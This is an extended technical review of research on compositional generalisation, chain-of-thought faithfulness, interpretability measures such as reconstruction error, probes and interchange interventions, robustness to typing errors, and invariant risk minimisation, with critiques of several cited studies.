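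When rotate-rotate was the held-out pair, the models got every intermediate string right but almost every answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models copying the most similar chain from training. For APPLE, that would mean writing NCCYR correctly and then shifting it to CCYRN, instead of rotating it back to APPLE. Even the 0.01% of answers that were right seem to be coincidences. Rotation and shift both turn ANAN into NANA, so a model that confuses them still gets it right. The two operations give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%.

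The opposite pattern appeared when models trained only on rotate-shift were tested on shift-rotate. Every intermediate string was wrong but every answer was right, so scoring only the answers would have given 100% accuracy. The two orders always give the same result, so a model that wrote NCCYR where PPLEA belonged would still reach CCYRN.

A little fine-tuning repaired the failures. Models quickly learned a new pair when examples of it made up only 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, or about 70 examples if that is a share of all four-letter strings. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch, and the pair is no longer new after fine-tuning. But a model could not memorise the answers for hundreds of thousands of strings from 70 examples, so the models probably reused operations they had already learned. The networks trained on SCAN had also improved sharply after a few dozen combined "jump" examples.

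### Changes of length and format

Models trained only on four-letter strings scored zero on strings of two, three, five and six letters. One model returned a four-letter answer when given the five letters IGLLQ. Models trained only on puzzles with two operations also failed on puzzles with one or three. These failures are unsurprising, because a training set with only one length contains no evidence that length can vary. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had found the same with counting sequences. Performance on other lengths improved when Zhao and colleagues packed the training strings into blocks, which made the effective lengths more varied.

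The format tests inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in up to 30% of positions. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of edited positions rose, and insertions reduced it the most. These tests are flawed as measures of robustness because some edits change the problem. For example, deleting an operation changes the right answer. The inserted "noise" token also never occurred in training, so the models could not have learned to ignore it.

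### Why the bound does not explain the failures

Zhao and colleagues argue that the success of a chain of thought depends on how far the test data differ from the training data. They support this with a bound, which they state holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

R_test is the expected loss on test problems, R_train is the average loss on the n training examples, and B is the largest possible loss. The last term allows for chance in the choice of training examples. Δ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which for separate puzzles x is

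Δ = ½ Σₓ |P_train(x) − P_test(x)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no puzzle in common.

In all three failed task tests, the training and test sets share no puzzles, so Δ is 1. The upper bound on the test loss is then at least 2B, which is vacuous because the loss can never exceed B. The bound is also the same for all three tests, so it cannot explain why the edit distance rose from 0.13 to 0.30.

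The fine-tuning results show the problem more clearly. If a share λ of the training data comes from the test distribution, Δ falls from 1 to 1 − λ. With λ = 0.00015, the distance term falls only from 2B to 1.9997B, yet the models went from failure to success.

An upper bound on the loss does not show that a model will fail, since a program that performed both operations perfectly would have zero loss even when Δ is 1. The proof also has a gap, because its last term is valid for a model chosen independently of the n examples, whereas a trained model has been fitted to them and may have memorised them.

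Zhao and colleagues also propose a novelty score that counts new letters, operations and combinations, and it ranks the three tests in the observed order. However, they derive the predicted exponential decline in accuracy by assuming that each kind of novelty independently multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor, so the derivation adds no evidence for the decline.

A more informative measure compares how often each operation fills each position. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, define it for sequences of k operations as

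D_pos = (1/k) Σᵢ Σ_f P_test(f at i) ln[P_test(f at i) / P_train(f at i)].

D_pos can distinguish between distribution shifts even when training and test have no sequence in common. Suppose DataAlchemy's training set contains equal numbers of every pair of operations except shift-shift. Shift then fills each position a third of the time in training and always in the test, so D_pos is ln 3, or about 1.1. DataAlchemy's new-composition test therefore changes how often operations fill each position as well as how they combine. If shift never appears in training, D_pos is infinite. Pruthi and colleagues found that accuracy declined steadily as D_pos rose.

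### Whether two operations are enough

With only two operations, holding out one pair lets a model learn a shortcut. If training omits rotate-rotate, every puzzle that begins with a rotation continues with a shift. A model can learn "after a rotation, shift" and ignore the next operation specified in the puzzle, without making any mistakes in training. On rotate-rotate, this rule produces the right intermediate string and the wrong answer, as observed. With more operations in more varied combinations, such a rule would fail during training.

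Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on six operations. In one dataset, each operation replaces letters according to its own random lookup table. In the other, the operations are varied functions, such as sorting a string or extracting its vowels. The transformers trained on 80% of the possible sequences of a given length and were tested on the remaining 20%. Models that wrote intermediate results were nearly perfect on the new sequences in both datasets, including sequences of just two operations. Models that wrote only the final answer scored zero on the lookup tables.

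This is strong evidence that DataAlchemy's failure on new compositions isn't due to a general inability of transformers to combine learned steps. It doesn't prove that the number of operations caused the difference in results, because the datasets and training settings also differed. A direct test would add operations to DataAlchemy one at a time. Zhao and colleagues tried a third operation, reversing the string, but each of these experiments combined it only with shift, so the models still had only two operations to learn from. Accuracy on new pairs was at most about 10%.

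The earlier *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) also found that transformers could learn from a small share of compositions and generalise to vastly more. Writing intermediate outputs helped, but biases in the order of operations during training caused failures on some combinations. Even Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models did well only when the number of operations was close to that seen in training.

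The study also helps explain how models can reach right answers through wrong steps. Two sequences of operations are equivalent if they compute the same function, as rotate-shift and shift-rotate do. On the varied functions, models that wrote only the answer scored near zero when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, and roughly 80% when all did. Step-by-step models sometimes reached the right answer on these functions through wrong steps. On the lookup tables, where no two sequences were equivalent, the step-by-step models were as accurate on steps as on answers. A new sequence is therefore a demanding test only if it also computes a new function.

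### More pictures or more combinations

Experiments with images separate the amount of training data from its diversity. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained a standard image network to name two attributes of a picture, such as colour and shape. In their (n, k) framework, each attribute has n possible values, and each value appears in k training combinations. With n = 4 and k = 2, training covers 8 of the 16 combinations.

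With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but accuracy on unseen ones was typically 27% to 95% lower. In each dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute fell much less, in some cases by only 3%. On handwritten digits in different colours, accuracy in naming the digit fell by about 78%, to below the 33% expected from guessing. A shortcut can explain a score that low. Each colour appears with only two of the three digits in training and with the third in the test, so a network that uses colour as a clue to the digit will rule out the right answer.

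Training on four times as many pictures made little difference, and accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60% to 80% lower. But this experiment used k = 1, so every colour appeared with exactly one digit or shape. A network could therefore fit the labels without separating the two attributes, however many pictures it trained on. The result shows that more pictures cannot replace missing combinations, but leaves open whether they help once the combinations are varied.

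Increasing n while keeping the number of pictures fixed improved accuracy, as did increasing k with n fixed. The networks did no better than chance on unseen combinations when training covered less than 10% of all possible combinations. They scored 60% to 80% when it covered between a quarter and three quarters, and above 90% on most datasets when it covered more than three quarters. Uselis and colleagues chose the version of each network that scored highest on the test set, so these figures are optimistic.

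Covering three quarters of all combinations is impractical when there are many attributes. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, give some reason to think that the required share falls as the number of parts grows. Each of their tasks combines up to K of M modules into a function

f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σₘ zₘΘₘx).

Here x is a list of numbers, Θₘ is the matrix of weights for module m, and zₘ is the module's strength, which is zero if the task does not use the module. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and Ω is an output matrix shared by all tasks. Redhardt and colleagues trained an ordinary feedforward network to take x and a description of the task as input, and tested it on tasks withheld from training. The number of training tasks it needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks did better when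 trained on enough tasks.

They proved that the number of neurons needed to approximate every task in such a family grows only in proportion to M, while the number of tasks grows far faster. The proof shows that a compact solution exists but does not show that training will find it. Coverage mattered in these experiments too, as the networks generalised poorly if a module was missing from training, if two groups of modules never appeared together, or if some modules were rare. The tasks are simpler than DataAlchemy's in one respect, because the modules are added together, so their order does not matter.

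Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and found that size did not prevent the failures. This is compatible with Redhardt and colleagues' result, because even the larger models had only DataAlchemy's few combinations to learn from.

### More kinds of phrase

Diversity in the training data can also help models handle new sentence structures, such as the COGS case where phrases like "on the plate" modify objects in training but subjects in testing. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, added other kinds of noun phrase to the training set without including the tested structure. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

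| Added to training | Accuracy on the held-out structure (%) |
|---|---|
| More sentences of the original kinds | 1.7 |
| Phrases such as "eating a bone", on subjects and objects | 16.8 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 |
| Relative clauses ("that walked") | 55.4 |
| Plural nouns | 69.3 |
| Verb tenses | 73.3 |
| Two artificial kinds of phrase | 92.4 |

Dataset size does not explain the rise, because the set in the first row had about as many words as the largest of the others. The tenses add no new kind of noun phrase, and their effect was no larger than the variation between runs. The final jump is less convincing because the artificial phrases, which consist of an invented word followed by a noun phrase, as in "the dog a2 a deck", closely resemble "the dog on a deck".

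These experiments also clarify why Wu and colleagues' added sentences, such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", helped. When Moisio and colleagues repeated the experiment, phrases like "painting the spaceship" raised accuracy to 32.0% if they appeared on both subjects and objects, but only to 0.2% if they appeared on subjects alone. The training data apparently had to show that subjects and objects accept the same kinds of phrase, not just that a subject can carry one.

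Moisio and colleagues found the same effect in variants of SCAN with new verbs and new structures. Accuracy on held-out items rose from 0–3% to 60–90% as training included more items of the same kind. Compound divergence, which measures how much the training and test data differ, also rose because the added items did not appear in the test. This counts against Zhao and colleagues' claim that the size of the difference determines success. It also contrasts with the results on CFQ, where accuracy was lower when divergence was greater. Adding irrelevant variety to a training set can make it less similar to the test set while teaching the model which parts are interchangeable.

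### Larger models and the word "mirage"

To check whether their findings extend to pretrained models, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on DataAlchemy puzzles. Both models scored 100% on familiar pairs of operations. On the new composition, Llama scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%, and both scored zero when the test included a new operation. After training on two-operation puzzles, both failed completely on one-operation puzzles, and the best score on three-operation puzzles was 0.26%.

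These results are better evidence about narrow fine-tuning than about the models' usual reasoning. Fine-tuning ran for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples in a rigid format. That much repetition could easily teach a model to follow a fixed template. A better test of the original models would be to explain rotation and shift in plain English and then ask for a combination, without any fine-tuning.

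Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Goedecke disputes this in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, arguing that rotating letters is computation rather than reasoning, because the solver never has to choose between approaches or abandon a bad one. Goedecke also objects that the main model, with about 600,000 parameters, was too small to show what larger ones can do, and that the study neither defines "real" reasoning nor tests people, who also rely on familiar patterns and often fail outside their field.

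The objection about computation is persuasive because a model that cannot reconsider its steps differs in an important way from current reasoning models. The objection about size is weaker, given the results for models with up to 14 billion parameters, though none of those models was trained on a wide range of combinations. People might also do better than the models. Someone who had worked out what each operation does would probably manage rotate-rotate immediately, but they would draw on years of experience with symbols that keep their meaning, which a model trained from scratch on three pairs lacks.

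Other studies support part of the "mirage" claim, that written steps can be a poor guide to how a model reaches its answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a 2025 experiment from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory in which replacing correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not reduce performance on a formal reasoning task. Models trained only on correct steps also sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct answer. These results are a problem for anyone who uses the steps to check a model's work, but they do not show that the model will fail on new combinations.

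## Measuring invariance and compositional structure inside the network

If a model's written steps are a poor guide to how it reaches an answer, researchers can instead examine its internal states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token at each layer. Two models with the same score may compute their answers in different ways, and their internal states can reveal the difference. Vegner and colleagues cite a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn extremely well, but its routes implied streets that do not exist, and far fewer of its routes were valid after a forced detour. A network with an accurate map could have scored the same on ordinary journeys.

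Low scores can also mislead, because a later layer may corrupt a correct representation from an earlier one. Training the earlier layers better would then be wasted effort.

### Distance between a problem and its rewording

Let h(x) be the internal state for input x at a chosen layer, and let d be a distance between states. To measure how far a rewording T moves the state, a tester can compute

mean d(h(x), h(Tx)) / mean d(h(x), h(x′)),

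where x′ is an unrelated input. The ratio is near 0 if rewording hardly changes the state, and near 1 if a reworded problem is as far from the original as an unrelated one. Suppose the state for a problem is (3, 4), its rewording gives (3, 5) and an unrelated problem gives (9, 12). The distances are 1 and 10, so the ratio is 0.1. Without the division, a network could appear more invariant just because all its states were small.

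*Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) made a stricter comparison, using unrelated questions that shared many words with the originals. These questions were closer to the originals in wording than the paraphrases were (an average similarity of 0.61 against 0.51), but the paraphrases were closer in the network's internal space.

Measured invariance depends on the layer. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models by checking whether sentences that are close together in one are also close together in the other. The agreement score was 0.47 when both models received the same sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases and 0.22 when one received scrambled sentences. In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences matched better than paraphrases. Early layers seem to reflect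 which words are present, while later layers seem to reflect more of the sentence's meaning. *TokDrift* (2025) found a similar pattern in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using code rewrites that preserved meaning. The model's states before and after a rewrite were most alike in the middle layers and less alike at the output.

The same text can produce different internal states if it is split into tokens differently. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) measured these differences in OLMo-2-7B, using typing errors as a baseline. The states for unusual splits clustered together but differed from one another.

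A low ratio is neither sufficient nor necessary for the answer to stay the same, because later layers can be sensitive to a small shift and insensitive to a large one. It also helps to measure how far the state moves when a number in the problem changes. If changing 4 boxes to 5 moves the state less than a paraphrase does, a low ratio for paraphrases is not very informative.

### Rebuilding a whole from its parts

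To measure compositional structure, Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed the tree reconstruction error. The tester supplies each input's parts and how they combine, such as "blue" and "triangle" for a picture of a blue triangle. The tester also chooses a rule for combining representations, such as addition. An optimisation program then looks for one representation per part that makes the combinations match the network's actual states as closely as possible. For a picture x with parts a and b, the error is

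TRE(x) = d(h(x), η_a * η_b),

where η_a and η_b are the fitted representations of the parts and * is the combining rule. The score for a dataset is the average over its inputs.

Suppose each picture's state is a single number and the rule is addition.

| Picture | Regular network | Irregular network |
|---|---|---|
| Blue triangle | 5 | 5 |
| Blue square | 3 | 3 |
| Red triangle | 4 | 4 |
| Red square | 2 | 6 |

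In the regular network, blue = 3, red = 2, triangle = 2 and square = 0 reproduce every state, so the error is zero. In the irregular network, the smallest possible total error is 4, an average of 1 per picture.

As with the general definition of a compositional function, the combining rule must be restricted, or it could fit anything. Some kinds of representation are also easier to break into parts than others, so *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides the error by the error obtained with randomly assigned parts. A ratio near 1 means the real parts explain the states no better than randomly assigned ones.

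In one test, Andreas trained vectors for words and two-word phrases on newspaper text. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, while "lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest. The errors correlated only modestly (−0.34) with people's judgements of which phrases mean what their words suggest.

Andreas also tested whether reconstruction error was linked to generalisation, using 100 pairs of trained networks. In each pair, a "speaker" described two objects in an invented code and a "listener" had to identify them. Training left out a third of the possible object pairs. Codes with low reconstruction error had a smaller gap between training and test performance (r = 0.50), but they also tended to perform worse overall. Many of them came from speakers that sent the same message for all objects, which makes a code perfectly regular but useless. Some irregular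 codes also generalised well. On new pairs, a code with an error of 4.30 earned a reward of 0.61, while one with an error of 2.96 earned 0.59.

### Homomorphism error as a measure and a training penalty

Tree reconstruction error fits new representations for the parts, while another approach uses the network's own states for them and fits the operation that combines them. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) did this for phrases in language models. An and Du (2026) call their version homomorphism error in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*.

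A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves a way of combining things. The logarithm is an example, because log(a × b) = log a + log b. Here the mapping goes from commands to internal states, and the error at a given layer is

HE = mean d(h(e₁ ∘ e₂), h(e₁) ⋆ h(e₂)),

where ∘ combines two expressions and ⋆ is a learned operation on their states. Suppose the states for "walk", "jump" and "run" are 1, 2 and 3. If the states for the same words followed by "twice" are 3, 5 and 7, the operation "double and add 1" predicts them all and the error is zero. If the last state is 10 instead of 7, the best straight-line rule leaves a mean squared error of 0.5.

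An and Du trained small transformers from scratch on commands like those in SCAN. They measured one error for modifiers such as "twice" and another for sequences joined by "then". To make learning harder, they inserted up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", into the training commands as noise. As the number of inserted words rose from 0 to 15, average accuracy on the test commands fell from about 47% to 42%. The modifier error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, while the sequence error hardly changed. A curve fitted to the modifier error accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy across noise levels.

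That figure is weaker evidence of prediction than it sounds, because An and Du fitted the curve to the same results they used to judge it, and accuracy varied by only about five points. The inserted words affected both quantities, so a count of those words might have predicted accuracy just as well. The test commands contained 5 to 12 actions, while the training commands in this experiment had at most two, so the test measured generalisation to longer sequences at least as much as to new combinations.

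They then added the modifier error to the training loss:

L = L_CE + λ × (average modifier HE at layers 2 and 4).

L_CE is the ordinary token-prediction loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Across five random seeds, the penalty reduced the modifier error (p = 0.00011) and the sequence error (p = 0.001), and raised test accuracy (p = 0.023). This is better evidence than the correlation because An and Du changed the training objective while keeping the seeds and noise levels the same.

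However, the paper does not establish that better composition caused the gain. It defines the state of "jump twice" as the average of the states at "jump" and "twice". The learned operation in the penalty receives the same two states, so it could match the target exactly by averaging them, whatever the transformer had learned. The error is also not divided by the distance between the states of unrelated inputs, so the transformer could reduce it by shrinking its states. Comparing this penalty with one on the size of the states would help to rule out shrinking as the explanation for the gain.

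### Probes and unused information

Researchers who want to know whether a state contains a particular fact often use a probe. This is a small model, usually linear, that they train to predict the fact from the state:

prediction = w · h + b.

The weights w and the constant b are fitted to examples with known answers. If h = (2, 5), w = (1, 2) and b = −2, the probe predicts 2 + 10 − 2 = 10.

A probe can succeed even if the network does not use the information the probe recovers. In this example, that would happen if later layers depended only on the first number in h. Changing the second number from 5 to 6 would then move the probe's prediction from 10 to 12 without affecting the network's answer. Vegner and colleagues also cite experiments in which probes recovered properties that were random noise in the training data and irrelevant to the task. More generally, *Information Structure in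 Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) notes that researchers have found it difficult to relate properties of internal states to behaviour.

In a simple counting task, some models seem not to use information they represent internally. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times. Two Qwen models answered 10, but Llama-3.2-1B and the smallest Qwen model answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Probes nevertheless predicted the right count from the internal states of all five models. For Llama-3.2-1B, the probes' R² was above 0.99 at every layer after the input embedding.

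Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to blocks about 85% to 93% of the way through the networks and concluded that these blocks overwrite a correct count. Separating the words with commas instead of spaces made Llama-3.2-3B answer correctly. Replacing the output of that model's suspected block with an average from other prompts changed its answer from 14 to 11, which is closer but still wrong. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the suspected block left the answer for ten apples at 8.

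The probes could have predicted the count from the length of the prompt, which would be a simpler explanation of their results. Venkatesh fitted each probe to only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repeated words, and a longer list also puts the final token in a later position. Adding varying numbers of other words would separate the count from the prompt length. In Llama-3.2-1B, the state entering the suspect block already favoured 12 as the answer for every tested list of 8 to 15 words. The block changed one wrong answer into another, so the claim that it overwrote a correct one is doubtful for this model.

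### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention copies an internal state from one run of a network into another to test whether the network uses a particular piece of information. The researcher first hypothesizes what the state stores and works out what the network's answer should be after the copy.

In the combined problem, Mia has 19 pencils left and pays 3 cents to sharpen each, or 57 cents in all. In a second problem, she has 38 left and pays 4 cents each, or 152 cents in all. A researcher hypothesizes that a certain state in the model's middle layers stores the number of pencils left. To test this, the researcher runs the model on the second problem, saves that state, and inserts it at the same place while the model solves the first.

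| Answer after the copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 38 × 3 = 114 | The state carries the number of pencils left |
| 19 × 4 = 76 | It carries the price |
| 152 | It carries the final answer, or everything needed for it |
| 57 | The model does not use this state for the answer, or other states carry the same information |
| Another number | The copy disrupted the calculation, or the hypothesis is wrong |

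If f is the model, b the problem being solved and s the source of the copied state, the hypothesis predicts

f(b, with h replaced by h(s)) = pencils(s) × price(b).

The score is the share of problem pairs for which this holds. One success could be a coincidence, so the researcher needs many pairs, chosen so that the competing explanations give different answers. The model must also solve both original problems, or there is no correct calculation to trace.

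Copying a state is a more specific test than switching a component off. If switching off a block changes the answer, the block matters, but it could matter for many reasons. An answer of exactly 114 is hard to explain unless the copied state carries the number of pencils. But a positive result applies only to the kinds of problem tested. The same model might calculate differently when the numbers are larger or the story has an irrelevant sentence, so a claim about robustness requires repeating the intervention on altered problems.

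### Attention after typing errors

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to study typing errors, copying internal states from a run on the correct text into a run on the misspelt text. It tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K and three other benchmarks. With errors in 10% of the words, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when the errors were wrong keystrokes, and to 56.9% when they were swaps of neighbouring letters. Adding fillers such as "um" left it at 84.0%.

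Misspelling a familiar word often splits it into several unusual tokens. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of attention that goes to these tokens and called it the diversion ratio. It is calculated the same way as attention dilution across several problems, but for the misspelt words. When 30% of words had swapped letters, the ratio was 0.53 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.17 in Llama-3.1-8B. It stayed below 0.025 for fillers.

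The size of the ratio did not explain which problems the models got wrong. Llama-3.1-8B directed less attention to misspelt tokens on GSM8K than on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but lost several times as much accuracy on GSM8K. Reducing attention to unusual tokens lowered GSM8K accuracy by up to 31 points. The models were probably using the fragments to work out the intended words.

To separate the effects of attention and token content, Zhu and colleagues copied one or both from the run on the correct text. The table gives the share of lost GSM8K accuracy that each copy recovered. A negative figure means accuracy fell further.

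| Copied from the correct text | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | Gemma-2-9B (%) | Qwen3.5-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −41 | −25 | −59 | −164 |
| Token content | 56 | 25 | −27 | 21 |
| Both | 71 | 54 | 45 | −50 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention and content depend on each other, so repairing only one does not reliably help. The pattern of results supports this, but each figure comes from 100 problems and many are imprecise. Qwen's results are especially unstable because it had lost only 14 points. The copying itself may also have done damage, because the misspelt text has more tokens than the original and the two runs do not line up exactly. Copying both attention and content should nearly recreate the original run, yet it recovered at most 71% of the loss. Replacing the misspelt words' tokens with the correct ones recovered all of it.

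The location of the errors mattered more than the diversion ratio. In maths problems with irrelevant sentences, swapping letters in the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21 points, while swapping them in an irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5. Among GSM8K problems that models had originally solved, answers became wrong 77% of the time when an error affected a number and 33% otherwise.

Some of these failures don't show a lack of robustness, because the typing errors changed the problem. Swapping the digits of 48, for example, gives 84, which changes the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could recover the original number from the altered text, but they still describe the changes as preserving meaning and mark the answer to the altered problem wrong. Leaving all numbers intact would give a fairer estimate of how much typing errors impair reasoning.

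### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

If internal measurements reveal how a model reasons, they should help predict when it will fail. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that tests this on olympiad mathematics. An entrant receives a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change. The entrant's program must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change. It may use the model's weights, internal states and token probabilities.

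For a problem X, a model M and a set of changed versions ΔX, the label is

0 (spurious) if M(X) is right and M(ΔX) is wrong for most versions,
1 (robust) otherwise.

The changes to the problems include rephrasing, new names, typos, irrelevant facts and a different setting for the same mathematics. Some versions remove information so that the problem has no solution. The organisers planned to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for testing, with at least eight models, which gives about 240 test cases. They also planned to leave out unclear cases, such as problems that a model solves only some of the time. One track has no limit on model size, and the other is for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

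Before the competition, the organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A probe of the internal state at the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time, and a method based on the model's confidence while it wrote its solution was right 69% of the time. The margins of error were 7.5 and 10 points, and guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the probe may have been no better than guessing. The confidence method does not require knowing how the model reasons, so a high score in the competition would not by itself show that anyone had found a robust mechanism.

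Another possible shortcut is to identify the model and ignore how it solved the problem. According to the competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, the public validation set covers every type of model in the test. A program using this shortcut could therefore score above chance if some models are robust more often than others. The organisers planned to report separate scores for each model, which would help to detect this.

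The website set the final deadline for 25 October 2026 and a workshop for 11 December. No final ranking appears to have been published by 5 December. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes the method one entrant submitted to both tracks and analyses the labels. The method predicts robustness from difficulty. It applies probes to the model's internal states for the problem to estimate how long a reference model's reasoning would be.

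The analysis found that most of the competition's labels are determined by a single kind of change, an added premise that contradicts the problem. On the MATH collection, a change of setting determines most labels, which explains why methods trained on one set of labels did not transfer to the other. A method that scores well in the competition may therefore mainly predict how models handle contradictions, rather than whether they give the same answer to an equivalent problem.

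The entrant also tested whether the model uses the difficulty information that the probe detects. At the strength tested, altering the internal states changed the probe's estimate but not the length of the model's reasoning. The probe may still help predict failures, but the experiment gives no evidence that the information it detects causes them.

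## Training for the same answer across variants

The homomorphism penalty acts on a network's internal states. More often, researchers work on its answers, training the network to give the same one to every variant of a problem. They add altered examples to the training data, penalise disagreement between the answers to different variants, or look for features whose relation to the answer is stable across data sources.

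### Three training losses

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the network's answer f(xᵢ) is from the right answer yᵢ. Data augmentation keeps this loss but applies a random change T to each example:

L_aug = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(Txᵢ), yᵢ).

If T changes the right answer, as new numbers usually do, yᵢ must change with it.

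A consistency loss adds a term for disagreement:

L_con = (1/n) Σᵢ [ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ d(f(xᵢ), f(Txᵢ))].

Here d is a distance between two outputs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Computing the penalty doesn't require the correct answer, so it also works on unlabelled problems. But a network trained on the penalty alone could minimise it by giving every problem the same answer.

Both methods require the researcher to know in advance which changes should not matter. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed, tries to discover this from the data. The researcher keeps the training data in separate environments, such as photographs from different countries. The network consists of a representation Φ and a classifier w that uses it, and Φ is acceptable only if a single classifier is the best one in every environment:

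minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_v Rₑ(v∘Φ) for every environment e,

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. This problem is hard to solve, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

L_IRM = Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ (∂Rₑ(wΦ)/∂w at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero if making the network slightly more or less confident would not reduce its loss in that environment.

### Coloured digits

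Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They labelled digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and digits from 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a network that recognised every digit would still be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% at test. A network that used colour alone would score 85% in training and 10% at test.

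| Method | Training environments (%) | Test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

The penalty works because colour is more reliable in one training environment than in the other. Suppose a network assigns 85% probability to the label that matches the colour. It is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other, so the derivatives are about 0.087 and −0.087. A network that assigns 75% probability to the label suggested by the digit has the right confidence in both environments, so both derivatives are zero.

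However, the penalty on the colour rule is small. The squared derivatives add up to 0.015, while the rule's ordinary loss, summed over the two environments, is 0.28 lower than the digit rule's. λ must therefore exceed about 19 for the digit rule to have the lower total loss.

### Shortcuts that look stable

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that IRM can keep shortcuts if there are too few training environments. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while others, called environmental features, have one that varies across environments. If the data and the representation are linear, the best solution to IRM ignores the environmental features only when there are more training environments than environmental features.

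To see why, suppose the thickness of each image's border is a second shortcut. The table gives each feature's strength, which is its average value for label 1. For label 0, the average has the opposite sign. The random variation around these averages is the same everywhere.

| Environment | Colour | Border | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Test | −2 | −1 | −3 |

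Neither shortcut is stable, but their sum is equally reliable in both training environments, so IRM's objective does not rule it out. The sum also lowers the training loss because it adds information that the digit does not provide. A third training environment with strengths of 2 and 2 would expose the problem, since the sum would be 4. The original coloured digits had two environments and only one shortcut. Photographs can contain many more shortcuts, such as backgrounds and lighting, than there are training environments.

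For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores environmental features on inputs near the training data and uses them on all other inputs. It matches the ideal predictor on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, so its IRM penalty is very small. If the correlation between the environmental features and the label is reversed at test time, the predictor is almost always wrong. The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it.

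IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, has further weaknesses. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that it failed on variants of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour was the stable feature and the digit was the shortcut.

Some researchers responded by changing the method. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proved that invariance alone is insufficient for some classification tasks, and that also limiting how much information the representation carries fixes key failures. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) presents an algorithm for which the required number of environments can grow more slowly than the number of shortcut features, but this is guaranteed only for linear data under fairly special assumptions.

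### DomainBed and later comparisons

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both worked on the original IRM paper, tested whether such methods help in practice. Their test suite, DomainBed, compares ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, holding out one environment at a time for testing. They trained 45,900 networks and used the same hyperparameter search for every method. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. With hyperparameters chosen on held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best method, CORAL, 67.2%.

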